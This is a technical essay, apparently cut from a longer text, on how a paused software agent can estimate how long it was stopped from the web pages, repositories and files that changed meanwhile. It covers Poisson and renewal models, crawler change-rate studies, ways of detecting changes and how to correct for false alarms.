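Some pages are nearly useless for estimating a given pause, because the agent could have predicted before looking whether they had changed. After three hours, a page that changes once a year will almost certainly be the same, and a page that changes every minute will almost certainly be different.

The relative standard error from n pages with the same rate makes this exact. Writing x for λt, the average number of changes per page during the pause, the error is

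√(e^x − 1) / (x√n)

when n is large. It is smallest where x = 2(1 − e^(−x)), and the solution is x = 1.59. A page with that rate has an 80 per cent chance of having changed. One might expect a 50 per cent chance to be best, since the result is then hardest to predict. But the agent wants to tell a pause from one that is, say, 10 per cent longer, and on a faster page that extra 10 per cent adds more expected changes. Up to x = 1.59, this gain outweighs the growing chance that the page would have changed anyway.

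| Average changes per page (λt) | Chance that a page has changed | Pages needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1,050 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 260 |
| 1 | 63% | 170 |
| 1.59 | 80% | 155 |
| 3 | 95% | 210 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 590 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Cho calculated the error numerically and found nearly the same optimum for crawlers. The error was smallest at about r = 1.5, or about 1.35 with only 20 visits. These figures are slightly below 1.59, the value for large n, because they apply to small numbers of visits and include the added 0.5. Cho advises visiting a page about every ten days if it is expected to change weekly. Conversely, an agent that expects a ten-day pause will learn most from pages that change about every six days.

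The table shows that an agent should err towards pages that change too slowly rather than too fast. About 680 pages that are ten times too slow are as useful as 155 well-chosen ones. Pages that are ten times too fast are practically useless, because at x = 15.9 the chance that any of 800 pages is still unchanged is about one in 10,000.

An agent that doesn't know even roughly how long it may stop needs to track pages that change at different rates. Suppose it tracks four groups of 200 pages, whose average intervals between changes are one hour, ten hours, 100 hours (about four days) and 1,000 hours (about six weeks). For any pause between one hour and 1,000 hours, at least one group will change at close to the most informative rate, and the relative error stays between about 8 and 10 per cent. If all 800 pages shared the best rate for one particular pause, the error at that length would be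 4.4 per cent, about half as much, but practically all of them would have changed after a pause ten times as long.

Such a spread also gives the agent a rough estimate of the pause before it solves anything. If nearly all the hourly and ten-hourly pages have changed, about half of the 100-hour pages have, and hardly any of the slowest have, the pause lasted around three days.

### How bacteriologists count microbes

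Bacteriologists have used the same likelihood for over a century. To estimate how many live bacteria a water sample contains, they put measured volumes of it into tubes of nutrient broth and wait. A tube turns cloudy if it received any live bacteria, whether one or a thousand, and otherwise stays clear. If the bacteria are scattered at random with density d, a tube that received volume v of the sample stays clear with probability e^(−dv). The unknown density corresponds to the length of the pause, the volume to a page's change rate, and a cloudy tube to a changed page.

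In 1915 McCrady worked out how to calculate bacterial density from the pattern of cloudy and clear tubes, by finding the density that makes the pattern most probable. Bacteriologists still call this density the most probable number. Fisher's 1922 paper setting out the theory of maximum likelihood uses the dilution method as an example. Cochran's 1950 guide for biologists covers both the choice of volumes and the calculation.

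Because the density may be anything from a few bacteria per litre to millions, laboratories use a series of dilutions, often tenfold, so that some tubes could turn out either cloudy or clear. The four groups of web pages above serve the same purpose for a pause of unknown length.

The two problems are similar enough that the same calculation solves both. In a common design, three tubes hold 10 millilitres each, three hold 1 and three hold 0.1. Suppose all three 10-millilitre tubes turn cloudy, along with one of the 1-millilitre tubes and none of the 0.1-millilitre tubes. The balance equation, with volumes in place of rates, gives 0.43 bacteria per millilitre. Now suppose three pages change ten times a day, three change daily and three change every ten days. If all of the fastest pages have changed, along with one of the daily pages and none of the slowest, the equation gives a pause of 0.43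 days, or about ten hours.

The method rests on two assumptions that Cochran states for microbes: the organisms are spread at random through the liquid without clumping, and any tube that receives one will show growth. Web pages can violate both. A change to a site's layout may alter 50 pages at once, and an agent that treats them as 50 independent records will be too sure of its answer. The second assumption fails when someone makes a change and then undoes it before the agent returns, though Warren and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen often. The simple model also does not account for the opposite error, in which a page seems to have changed because of a new advertisement or a visitor counter.

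### Learning each page's rate

The agent needs each page's λ before the pause begins. It can estimate λ with Cho's corrected formula if it has visited the pages regularly, or with his balance equation if its visits were irregular. Avrachenkov and colleagues offer three more methods for crawlers that visit at random times. All three update the estimate after each visit.

After ten weeks of daily visits to a page that changes weekly, the rate learned this way still has an error of about a third. But if the errors for 50 such pages are independent, they largely cancel in the pooled estimate. They contribute an error of only about 5 per cent, compared with the 23 per cent already present in the 3.5-day example. More months of visits would therefore barely improve the estimate of that pause, but more pages would help.

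An agent without its own log may be able to use a web archive instead. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of pages going back to 1996, and comparing each copy with the previous one shows whether the page changed between them, though the intervals are irregular. Warren and colleagues compared over two million copies of pages at 115,471 addresses from a web directory. News pages changed fastest, and reference pages were among the slowest. But copies were often weeks or months apart, so news pages that change many times a day appeared to change far less often than they do. The averages Warren and colleagues report don't correct for these missed changes.

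Jayawardana, Nwala and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data*, did correct for them by solving Cho's equation for the websites of 19,977 academics, using archived copies from 2015 to 2018. They counted a page as changed only if it had gained a link, since they wanted to find new publications. The median site changed every 74 days and the median homepage every 110 days. The intervals between updates roughly fit a Poisson process, though very short ones were rarer than the model predicts. An agent that used these rates but counted every change, even a corrected typo, would overestimate its pause.

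Another possible source is Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 100 billion pages. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, explains that Common Crawl's index stores a digest of every response, a short string of characters computed from the content. If two crawls hold different digests for the same address, the content differed. Someone could therefore estimate change rates for many pages by comparing the indexes, which take up under 200 gigabytes per crawl, instead of downloading the pages, which take up 50 to 100 terabytes. Changing a single character changes the digest, so these rates would include trivial changes.

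An agent has no history for a page it hasn't seen before, but it can use a rate of change from similar pages. Warren and colleagues suggest choosing that rate by domain, subject and depth within the site. Google's researchers had a similar problem, because Cho's equation has no finite, positive solution for a page that has changed at every visit so far or at none. When Grimes and Ford simulated a page that changed once a day, most of the first 10 to 15 estimates fell into one of these two cases.

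They solved this by giving each new page two imaginary visits, one that found a change and one that didn't. They chose the intervals so that these two records alone would match the spread of change rates in a sample of 10,000 real pages as closely as possible. In the version in *Keeping a Search Engine Index Fresh*, by Grimes, Ford and Tassone, the page has changed after one hour and then stays the same for 57 hours. With these intervals, Cho's equation gives a starting guess of one change every 57.5 hours, which real visits soon outweigh.

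The same device would work for estimating the pause. A designer who knows how long pauses usually last could add two imaginary pages to the agent's list, one changed and one unchanged, with rates that match those lengths. The equation would then have a solution even if every real page had changed, though in that case the upper end of the estimate would come from the designer's assumption, not the pages.

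If only a few pause lengths are possible, the agent can compare their probabilities. Cho does this for rates of change, using a page that is equally likely to change weekly or monthly. After one change in five days, the probability that the page changes weekly rises from 50 to 77 per cent, and after a second change in another five days it rises to 92 per cent. Suppose that operators pause an agent equally often for an hour of maintenance and for a three-day weekend. A page that changes once a day on average has a 4 per cent chance of changing in the hour and a 95 per cent chance of changing over the weekend. If the agent finds that the page changed, the probability of a weekend pause is 96 per cent. If nine pauses in ten are for maintenance, the same observation raises the probability of a weekend pause from 10 to only 72 per cent, and the agent should look at a second page.

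## Weekly web crawls, and telling a real change from noise

The number of changes an agent finds depends on what it counts as a change. The Stanford crawler recorded a change whenever a page's checksum differed. The checksum, a digest like those in Common Crawl's index, covered the whole page, including the markup (the code that controls layout), so a new advertisement counted as a change even if the page's owner had rewritten nothing. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition. Whether a corrected typo, a new header or a new advertisement counts depends on the purpose, and Google's and Bing's crawlers use different rules.

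### Two crawls in 2002 and 2003

*A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages* (Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues, 2003) measured how much the definition of a change matters. Their crawler downloaded 151 million pages in late 2002, then tried to fetch each one again every week for ten weeks. For every copy, it stored a checksum of the whole page and a compressed description of the text without markup.

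In 65.2 per cent of cases, a page was identical to its copy from the week before. In another 9.2 per cent, the checksum differed but the text seemed the same, which suggests that only the markup had changed. So 35 per cent of pages changed in a week judging by checksums, fairly close to the 39 per cent in the Stanford crawl, but only 26 per cent judging by text.

An agent therefore has to use the same test before and after the pause. If all pages changed at the same rate, the two shares would correspond to 0.43 and 0.30 changes a week. An agent that took its rate from a log of checksums but compared only text after the pause would estimate a seven-day pause at 4.8 days. If it took its rate from text comparisons and then compared checksums, it would estimate 10.1 days.

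Only about 3 per cent of pages lost most or all of their text in a week, but in the German domain 27 per cent did. When Fetterly and colleagues read some of the German pages, they found mostly pornographic spam that a program generated anew for each request. One machine served over 15 per cent of the German addresses in the crawl. Such a page looks different whether a second or a year has passed, so it can't help estimate the length of a pause.

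In *What's New on the Web?*, Ntoulas, Cho and Olston (2004) followed fewer pages for longer. They downloaded 154 popular sites every week for 51 weeks, about 4.4 million pages each time. Of the pages present in every download, about half never changed and about 15 per cent changed every week.

They also measured the size of each change by cosine distance, which compares how often each word occurs in two versions and gives more weight to rare words. It runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for no words in common. About 65 per cent of changes scored below 0.05, and they suggest that many of these came from advertisements, visit counters and "last updated" lines. The pages that changed every week mostly changed in the same place. These pages differed by about 17 per cent from one week to the next, but by only about 30 per cent from the first copy to the last.

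In both crawls, a page's past changes predicted its future ones. Ntoulas and colleagues compared successive three-month periods and found that for 80 per cent of pages, the cosine distance in the second was within 0.05 of that in the first. Pages that never changed inflate this figure, because they score zero both times. Ntoulas and colleagues also found that how often a page changed was a poor guide to how much it changed. An agent therefore can't work out the rate of substantial changes from a log of all changes. It has to apply its own test for substantial change to old copies of each page.

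### Three ways to compare two versions

The first method is to compare checksums. If the markup is removed first, a new banner image doesn't count as a change, but an updated visit counter or date in the text still does.

A second method measures how much text two versions share. Fetterly and colleagues cut each page into overlapping sequences of five words, called shingles. They defined similarity as the number of distinct shingles found in both versions divided by the number found in either. Changing one word alters the five shingles that contain it, so the similarity for a page of n words falls to (n − 5)/(n + 5), which is 98 per cent for a 500-word page.

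To save space, they kept a sample of 84 shingles per page, chosen so that the probability of each one matching between two versions of a page equals the versions' similarity. The sample can miss small edits. When one word changes in a 500-word page, all 84 still match about 19 per cent of the time, so some pages that seemed to differ only in markup may also have differed in a word or two.

The third method, simhash, reduces a page to a fingerprint of 64 bits (zeros and ones), as described in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007). Each word or phrase has a fixed 64-bit code and a weight. For each of the 64 positions, the program adds the weights of the words whose codes have a one there and subtracts the weights of the rest. The fingerprint gets a one where the total is positive and a zero where it is negative. Changing a few words shifts the totals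 only slightly, so few bits flip. The program treats two pages as the same if their fingerprints differ in no more than a chosen number of bits.

The table applies the three methods to an illustrative page of 500 different words with equal weights.

| What changed | Checksum of the whole page | Shingles in common | Simhash bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner image in the markup | differs | 100% | 0 |
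| Visit counter (one word) | differs | 98% | about 1 |
| Day in a displayed date (one word) | differs | 98% | about 1 |
| Price (one word) | differs | 98% | about 1 |
| Text advertisement (20 words) | differs | 91% | about 6 |

A threshold of three bits would usually ignore the counter and the date but not the text advertisement. A higher threshold would ignore the advertisement too, along with any real edit of the same size. To find the best compromise, Manku and colleagues judged pairs of pages by hand, counting two pages as duplicates if they differed only slightly, as in advertisements, counters or timestamps. At three bits, about three-quarters of the pairs the program matched were real duplicates, and it found about three-quarters of the duplicates in the sample. An agent can't use these figures as its own error rates, because the pairs came from a collection of eight billion pages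 and were not successive versions of one page.

No similarity threshold can separate a new price from a new visitor count, because both change one word. When the online shop lowered its free-shipping minimum from 100 to 50, simhash would probably have treated the old and new files as the same. This has little effect on the estimate of the pause if the agent learned its rates of change with the same test. An exact comparison is better for deciding whether a file is safe to use without re-reading it.

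Some of this "noise" can help estimate the length of the pause. A visit counter is a running total, like a wiki's revision count, so an agent that knows the usual number of visits per day can use it as another source. All three methods of comparison are still standard, and a course at the University of Southern California covers them together.

### The likelihood with errors

Two error probabilities describe any of these tests. The false-alarm probability, a, is the chance that a page looks changed when it hasn't changed. The miss probability, b, is the chance that a real change leaves no visible difference. A page looks unchanged only if there is no false alarm and it either hasn't changed or has changed in a way that the test misses. The probability that it looks changed is therefore

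P(looks changed) = 1 − (1 − a)(e^(−λt) + b(1 − e^(−λt)))

At t = 0, e^(−λt) is 1 and the formula gives a, since every apparent change is a false alarm. For a very long pause, e^(−λt) approaches zero and the formula gives 1 − (1 − a)b, less than 1 because some changed pages still look the same. If a is 5 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the probability rises from 5 per cent towards 90.5 per cent as the pause gets longer. With no errors, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−λt) again. The agent then estimates t by maximum likelihood, as before.

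Suppose an agent is paused for ten minutes and has snapshots of 200 pages that each change once a week on average (illustrative numbers). There is an 82 per cent chance that none has really changed, but with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about ten will look changed. If the agent doesn't account for false alarms, it estimates the pause as −ln(190/200) weeks, or 8.6 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.1 to 15.8 hours, which excludes the true ten minutes.

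If the agent knows that the false-alarm rate a is 5 per cent, it expects ten false alarms, and the estimate falls to zero. The upper limit is still 7.2 hours, because a few of the ten apparent changes could be real. The correction removes the bias, but these pages are still uninformative about a pause of minutes.

If all pages change at the same rate λ and no real change is missed, an uncorrected false-alarm rate a adds −ln(1 − a)/λ to the estimate, however long the pause was. When a is 5 per cent, this adds 8.6 hours for pages that change once a week on average, which matters little after a three-week pause. It adds three minutes for pages that change every hour and almost 19 days for pages that change once a year.

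The same false alarms distort the rates that the agent learned before the pause. If it visited the weekly pages every day and used the same test, Cho's formula would give a rate of 0.194 changes a day instead of 0.143. This error exactly cancels the effect of false alarms after the pause if the pause lasts one day, the interval between the visits. The agent would estimate 6.5 hours for a ten-minute pause and 5.4 days for a seven-day pause.

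The agent should leave out pages that fail to load, because a temporary network fault may be the cause, and counting these failures as changes would add false alarms. In the weekly crawls by Fetterly and colleagues, up to 15 per cent of attempts failed.

### Loading a page twice

The agent can estimate the false-alarm rate, a, by loading each page twice within a few seconds. Hardly any page really changes in that time, so a is roughly the share of pairs that differ. In an early experiment of this kind, described by Fetterly and colleagues, Sun and others downloaded 100,000 pages twice in immediate succession. About 40 per cent of the pages differed in size or in the number or size of their images and frames. At that false-alarm rate, an uncorrected estimate from pages that change weekly would be 3.6 days too long.

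An average over all pages hides large differences. A page with rotating advertisements may differ at every load, while a plain text file never does. If a is 1, the page looks changed after any pause, so the agent should drop it or compare only the passages that stay the same in both loads. Manku and colleagues list automatically removing advertisements and timestamps as an open question, and suggest that an exact checksum of the rest might then be enough.

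Double loading can also separate busy news pages from pages that differ at every load. Both could be among the 15 per cent of pages that changed every week in the crawl by Ntoulas and colleagues. The half of pages that never changed are less likely to give false alarms. After 50 comparisons without a difference, the agent can be 95 per cent confident that a page's false-alarm rate is below 6 per cent.

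Loading a page twice may still understate the noise. *A comparison of web privacy protection techniques* (2017) cites research in which the number of different advertisements on a page rose quickly over the first ten reloads. If a server kept showing the same advertisement for several minutes, two quick loads would look the same, although a load an hour later would differ. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) loads every page three times, partly because a 2023 study of 1.7 million pages found that even identical set-ups gave different results.

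False alarms cause trouble because they occur when a page is loaded, however short the pause. Errors that build up with time do less harm. Many sites publish sitemaps, files that list their pages and can signal when one has changed. Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked these signals for pages with declared sitemaps and found that fewer than one in five corresponded to a real change, while more than half of all changes came without a signal. Their model treats real and false signals as two Poisson processes, whose sum is also a Poisson process. An agent with a log of the signals could therefore estimate the pause as it would from edits, by dividing the number of signals by their usual total rate, including false ones.

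### Edits that someone undoes

If someone edits a page and undoes the edit before the agent returns, the agent will miss both changes when it compares the page with its snapshot. The two texts match exactly, so even a checksum shows no change, though a full history would show both. Fetterly and colleagues ask whether pages change and then change back, but their reported results compare only successive weekly copies.

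Missed changes make the pause look shorter than it was. In the earlier example, 20 of 50 weekly pages had changed, and Cho's formula, with its added 0.5, gave a pause of 3.5 days. If the test misses one in ten changed pages, the formula, adjusted for these misses, gives 4.1 days.

Treating b as constant is a simplification, because it can vary with the length of the gap. After a long pause, a page matches its snapshot only if people have undone every edit since, which is unlikely on a busy page. Small edits also accumulate until they pass a similarity threshold. In the year-long crawl, pages that changed 30 to 40 times differed from the previous version by 5 to 10 per cent on average, but their last copy differed from the first by more than half. A test that ignored differences below 20 per cent would miss most of the individual changes on such pages but still detect the difference after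 a year. The agent can allow for this by measuring b separately for short and long gaps, using pairs of old copies from pages with a full edit history.

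## Google's hourly crawl, and sources that are regular, bursty or quiet at night

Daily or weekly crawls can't show how changes are spaced within a day. For *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, Grimes and O'Brien (2008) fetched fast-changing pages every hour at Google. The spacing matters because all the error formulas so far assume that changes follow a Poisson process. Estimates of a pause are more precise than those formulas predict when the sources are regular, and less precise when they are bursty.

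### What changed from hour to hour

Grimes and O'Brien started with a Google crawl of over a billion documents, fetched a sample of pages from each site twice a day, and kept 29,000 that changed at least once every 48 hours on average. Their crawler then fetched these pages hourly. They analysed the 80 per cent that loaded at least 500 times in a row, which took about three weeks. A page counted as changed if its simhash fingerprint differed from the previous one by six bits or more.

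With Cho's correction for missed changes, over half the pages changed more than once every four hours. Many intervals between changes were exactly 24 hours, a peak that a Poisson process would not produce. Nearly 20 per cent of the pages fitted a regular hourly schedule better than a Poisson process. On both East Asian and Western European pages, changes were rarer during the local night and rarer still at weekends.

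Grimes and O'Brien call the case for the Poisson model "somewhat inconclusive". Few pages were strictly consistent with the model, but only a small portion differed from it significantly, so it is a tolerable first guess when the agent knows only that a page changes fast. The hourly group is harder to interpret, because a page that changes every ten minutes also looks different at every hourly visit. Grimes and O'Brien do not settle whether those hourly changes contain anything useful to a reader.

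### Visits that miss the pattern

A renewal process can model regular and bursty sources as well as Poisson ones. It treats the waits between changes as independent draws from one distribution, which can have any shape. A strictly regular source has waits of equal length, a Poisson source has exponentially distributed waits, and a bursty source has many short waits and a few very long ones.

Li, Cline and Loguinov (2015), in *Temporal Update Dynamics under Blind Sampling*, study how much of this distribution a visitor can recover by comparing copies of a page. They show that earlier methods give biased results unless the changes are Poisson or the visits are extremely frequent. They also report that assuming exponential waits between Wikipedia edits can make estimates of a crawler's download needs wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Avrachenkov and colleagues' good fit for one Wikipedia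 page may therefore not hold for others.

This bias can carry over into the agent's estimate. Suppose a program updates a page on the hour but skips one update in ten, and an hourly crawler finds the page changed on 90 of 100 visits (illustrative numbers). The true rate is 0.9 changes an hour, but Cho's formula gives 2.26 because it corrects for changes missed between visits, and here there were none. If the agent counts nine updates after a ten-hour pause, it divides by 2.26 and estimates about four hours.

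When a crawler's visits are synchronized with a page's updates, it can be impossible to tell from the log how often the page changes. If a page changes once a day and a crawler visits every two days, every visit finds a change. As Li and colleagues point out, the log would look the same if the page changed twice as often or half as often. If an agent with this log found that eight updates had occurred while it was paused, it couldn't tell whether the pause had lasted four, eight or 16 days.

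Their remedy is to visit at random times and compare every pair of stored copies, not just successive ones. A hundred visits give 4,950 pairs, though these overlap and so contain much less information than 4,950 separate tests. The visitor groups the pairs by the time between the two copies and records the share in which the page changed. As the log grows, this share approaches the probability that the page changes within a time t of a random moment:

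G(t) = λ × ∫₀ᵗ (1 − F(y)) dy

Here F(y) is the probability that a wait is no longer than y. The agent can use G directly, though a crawler's operators need a further calculation to get the distribution of waits from it. If the agent takes its snapshot at a time unrelated to the page's updates, G(t) is the probability that the page has changed by the end of a pause of length t. In the likelihood for changed-or-not records, the agent replaces 1 − e^(−λt) with G(t) and e^(−λt) with 1 − G(t).

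The table compares three sources that each average one change a day. The bursty source has two kinds of waits between changes, mixed in random order. Six-sevenths of the waits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 hours, and the rest follow one with a mean of four days.

| Length of pause | Strictly regular, unchanged | Poisson, unchanged | Bursty, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 61% | 66% |
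| 1 day | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| 3 days | 0% | 5% | 27% |
| 7 days | 0% | 0.1% | 10% |

The bursty source stays unchanged for so long because the snapshot usually falls within one of its long waits. Only one wait in seven is long, but the long ones take up four-sevenths of the time. The wait that contains a random moment is on average c² + 1 times as long as the overall average wait, where c is the standard deviation of the waits divided by their mean (Ross, 2005, *Renewal Theory bits and pieces*). A Poisson source has a c of 1. This bursty source has a c of 2, so its wait around the snapshot averages five days.

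An agent that treated many such pages as Poisson sources would find 27 per cent of them unchanged after three days and estimate a pause of only 1.3 days. The error is small for short pauses. Matloff (2005) proves in *Estimation of Internet File-Access/Modification Rates from Indirect Data* that the Poisson formula for a page's rate is nearly right for almost any distribution of waits between changes if the visits are close enough together. The agent's estimate of a short pause is nearly right too, because the chance of a change in a very short time is the rate multiplied by the time, however the changes are spaced. For a pause a tenth as long as the average wait, the Poisson estimate would be about 5 per cent too long for strictly regular pages and 4 per cent too short for the bursty ones.

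### Dates of the last change

Matloff mainly studies a different record, the date on which a file last changed, which web servers can send with the file. He estimates the rate of change from where that date falls in the interval between two visits. For a page that changes rarely, the last change falls halfway through the interval on average, and it moves towards the end as changes become more frequent, because each new date replaces the one before. If a page whose changes follow a Poisson process is visited daily, the last change falls on average 66 per cent of the way through the day at two changes a day and 90 per cent at ten.

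This method fails when changes cluster at one time of day. If a page changes once a day on average, always around noon, and is checked at midnight, the last change always falls in the middle of the interval and the formula gives a rate close to zero. The method based only on whether the page changed still gives the right rate. Matloff tested both methods on records of readers' visits to three of his own web pages, not on edits. The visits were less frequent at night, and the larger of the two estimates was within about 10 per cent of the true rate.

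How regularly a source changes determines how long the pause could have continued after the last change. In the earlier example of a page with two changes a day, last edited 2.2 days after the snapshot, the Poisson model gave an upper limit of 3.7 days. The limit would be 2.7 days if the page changed exactly every 12 hours, and 7.1 days if its changes came in bursts like those in the table. Li and colleagues describe last-edit dates as "now rare", so the agent will seldom have one. For instance, a page that a program builds on request counts as new at every download.

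### Three updates from a daily source

If a source changes exactly once a day and the agent counts three updates, the pause lasted between two and four days. It lasted at least two days because it included the first and third updates, which are two days apart. It lasted less than four because the updates just before and just after those three are four days apart, and both fell outside the pause.

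The same count from a less regular source gives a much less precise estimate of the pause. The lower two rows give 95 per cent confidence intervals, whereas the limits for the strictly regular source are certain.

| Source averaging one change a day | Length of pause after three changes |
|---|---|
| Strictly regular | 2 to 4 days |
| Poisson | 15 hours to 8.8 days |
| Bursty (c = 2) | 11 hours to 19 days |

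The agent can halve the first range if it knows when the source last changed before the snapshot. If the last change came six hours before the snapshot, the third update came 66 hours into the pause and the fourth was due at 90 hours, so the pause lasted between 2.75 and 3.75 days.

After a long pause, a source's regularity is useful only if the source counts or dates its changes, because any page that changes often will have changed by then.

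### How regularity affects the error

For long pauses, Ross gives a simple approximation. The number of changes roughly follows a normal distribution with mean λt and variance c²λt. The variance divided by the mean, which is called the dispersion, is therefore c². Dividing the count by the rate gives an estimate of t with a relative standard error of

c / √(λt)

A source with c = 2 needs four times as many changes as a Poisson source for the same precision, and one with c = 0.5 needs a quarter as many. Ross suggests that about 30 expected changes are enough for the approximation if c² is below 1.

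The dispersion takes time to reach c². Whitt and You (2019), in *The advantage of indices of dispersion in queueing approximations*, follow it as a function of the length of time over which one counts. For waits that are a mixture of two exponential distributions, the formula is

dispersion = c² − (c² − 1) × (1 − e^(−γt)) / (γt)

where γ (gamma) depends on the mixture. At t = 0 the dispersion is 1, as for a Poisson process, and it then rises towards c². The table applies the formula to an illustrative repository with 12 commits a day, in which six-sevenths of the waits average one hour and the rest average eight hours. Here c is again 2, and γ works out at 0.25 per hour.

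| Length of pause | Commits expected | Dispersion | Relative error | Relative error if Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 1.3 | 164% | 141% |
| 6 hours | 3 | 2.4 | 90% | 58% |
| 1 day | 12 | 3.5 | 54% | 29% |
| 1 week | 84 | 3.9 | 22% | 11% |

An hour is usually too short to contain a whole burst and the gap after it, so this pattern of bursts and gaps hardly affects the count. Over a week, the number of bursts matters more than the number of commits in each, and the error is twice what the Poisson formula gives.

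An agent with a long history can measure the dispersion directly. It cuts the history into stretches about as long as the pause might be, counts the changes in each, and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. This is safer than calculating c from the waits, because c² understates the long-run dispersion if short waits tend to follow short ones. But the direct method needs plenty of history, since with 20 stretches the measured dispersion is uncertain by about a third.

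### Giving regular sources more weight

When sources differ in regularity, the total number of changes is no longer the best basis for a pooled estimate. Taken alone, source i gives the estimate Nᵢ/λᵢ, with variance cᵢ²t/λᵢ over a long pause. The most precise weighted average of independent estimates gives each a weight in proportion to one divided by its variance. Since t is the same for all of them, the weights are proportional to λᵢ/cᵢ². Multiplying Nᵢ/λᵢ by this weight leaves Nᵢ/cᵢ², so the pooled estimate is

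t = (N₁/c₁² + N₂/c₂² + …) / (λ₁/c₁² + λ₂/c₂² + …)

Each source's count and rate are divided by that source's c². The standard error is √(t / (λ₁/c₁² + λ₂/c₂² + …)). If every source is Poisson, every c² is 1 and the estimate is N/Λ again.

In the earlier pool of 40 changes a day, a wiki page contributed 24, a repository 12 and 40 reference files four between them. If the repository's commits come in the bursts described above, its c² is 4, while the other sources keep a value of 1. The agent now counts 60 wiki edits, 50 commits and 10 changes to the files. Dividing the total of 120 by 40 gives a pause of three days. The weighted formula gives

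(60 + 50/4 + 10) / (24 + 12/4 + 4) = 82.5/31 = 2.7 days

The extra commits, which may be just a burst, count for a quarter as much. For a pause of 2.5 days, the estimate's typical error is about 6.8 hours with this weighting and 8.3 hours without it. The Poisson formula would have given an error of six hours.

The formula can't handle a strictly regular source, for which c is zero. For such a source, the agent should use the hard limits, as in the example with three daily updates, and combine them with the evidence from the other sources. A very small c also needs care, because the renewal model assumes that small delays add up. They do if a program waits about an hour after each update before making the next. If it runs at fixed times by the clock, a late update doesn't delay the next one, and the error stays below one interval however long the pause lasts.

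### Many slow sources together

The combined changes from many slow sources look like a Poisson process over a short pause, even if each source is regular or bursty. The 2009 paper *Poisson process approximation for dependent superposition of point processes* bounds the error of this approximation for independent renewal processes with few events each. Its example is telephone traffic, where each subscriber's calls form a renewal process and engineers treat the total as Poisson.

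The approximation works for a short pause because hardly any source changes twice, so the spacing of a source's changes hardly matters. Adding more sources doesn't stop the spacing from mattering over a longer pause. If the sources are independent and alike, their means and variances both add, so the total has the same ratio of variance to mean as a single source.

The table shows this for 1,000 illustrative files that each change every 30 days on average. The regular files change exactly every 30 days, starting from different days. The bursty files have the same mixture of waits as before, scaled to average 30 days.

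| Length of pause | Changes expected | Dispersion, regular files | Dispersion, bursty files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 15 days | 500 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 1 year | 12,167 | 0.01 | 3.5 |

After one day, the agent can use the plain estimate N/Λ and its Poisson error for either kind of file. After 30 days, each regular file has changed exactly once, so chance no longer affects the total. After a year, the error for the bursty files is almost twice the Poisson error, whether there are a thousand files or a million.

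*Queues with superposition arrival processes in heavy traffic* (Whitt, 1985) describes a similar problem in queues fed by many renewal processes. The result depends on whether the number of processes or the load on the queue grows first. Similarly, having many sources justifies the agent's use of the Poisson formula only if the pause is also short compared with each source's average time between changes.

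### Nights and weekends

The fall in changes at night is a different kind of irregularity, because the agent can predict it. Matloff describes a Poisson process whose rate varies with the time of day. The number of changes still follows a Poisson distribution, but its mean is the accumulated rate

m(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds

where λ(s) is the rate at a time s after the snapshot. To reverse this, the agent first estimates m from the count and then finds the time at which the accumulated rate reaches that value. It needs to know the time of day of its snapshot and the usual daily pattern.

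In an illustrative case, a group of sources has ten changes an hour between 08:00 and 20:00 and one an hour overnight. The agent takes its snapshot at 18:00.

| Time of restart | Length of pause | Changes expected |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | 2 hours | 20 |
| 02:00 | 8 hours | 26 |
| 08:00 | 14 hours | 32 |
| 10:00 | 16 hours | 52 |
| 18:00 the next day | 24 hours | 132 |

If the agent counts 26 changes, the best estimate is a restart at 02:00, after eight hours. The exact 95 per cent interval for the expected number of changes is 17.0 to 38.1, which corresponds to a restart between 19:42 and 08:37 the next morning, or a pause of 1.7 to 14.6 hours. If the snapshot had been at 09:00, the same 26 changes would have given an estimate of 2.6 hours, with an interval of 1.7 to 3.8 hours. The uncertainty in the number of changes is the same in both cases, but at night one more change corresponds to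 an hour instead of six minutes.

If the agent used the average rate over the whole day, 5.5 changes an hour, it would estimate a pause of 4.7 hours, with an interval of 3.1 to 6.9 hours, and would wrongly rule out any restart after about one in the morning.

Weekends widen the interval further. Suppose the quiet rate lasts from 20:00 on Friday to 08:00 on Monday. If the agent takes its snapshot at 18:00 on Friday and later counts 50 changes, it estimates a pause of 32 hours, with an interval from 19 to 48 hours. The calculation allows only for slowdowns that the agent expects.

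Daily cycles matter less over long periods, because most of the changes fall within complete days. Matloff also recommends using long periods to estimate rates of change. If a crawler visits every two hours and its operators suspect a daily pattern, they can combine the visits into windows of 480 hours, or 20 days. The average rate will then be roughly correct, but the agent still needs the hourly pattern to estimate the length of a pause that ends at night.

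The agent can also choose sources in different time zones. If a second group had the same pattern shifted by 12 hours, the two groups together would make 11 changes an hour at any time of day. An eight-hour pause from 18:00 would produce 88 changes on average, and the typical error would be 51 minutes, compared with about five hours for the first group alone. This would help less from Friday to Monday, since weekends largely coincide around the world.

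## The molecular clock, and sources that speed up or slow down together

The agent combines its sources by multiplying their separate probabilities, which is correct only if the sources change independently. Many don't, because a single action can change several at once. Ten mirrors of a page all change when the original does, a designer who edits a template changes every page that uses it, and one bot may update the same library in hundreds of repositories in an afternoon. Even sources that don't copy from each other may speed up or slow down together because of a holiday, an outage or a major news event.

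When sources copy each other, the agent has fewer independent observations than sources, but it can compensate by adding more sources. It is a worse problem if sources speed up or slow down together, because that limits the precision of the estimate no matter how many sources the agent tracks. Biologists face the same limit when they use genes to estimate how long ago two species split.

### Copied changes

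Suppose, for illustration, that an agent tracks 100 pages, ten on each of ten sites, and that each page changes once a day on average. Of these changes, 70% are edits to that page alone, and 30% are updates to the site's template, which change all ten of the site's pages at once.

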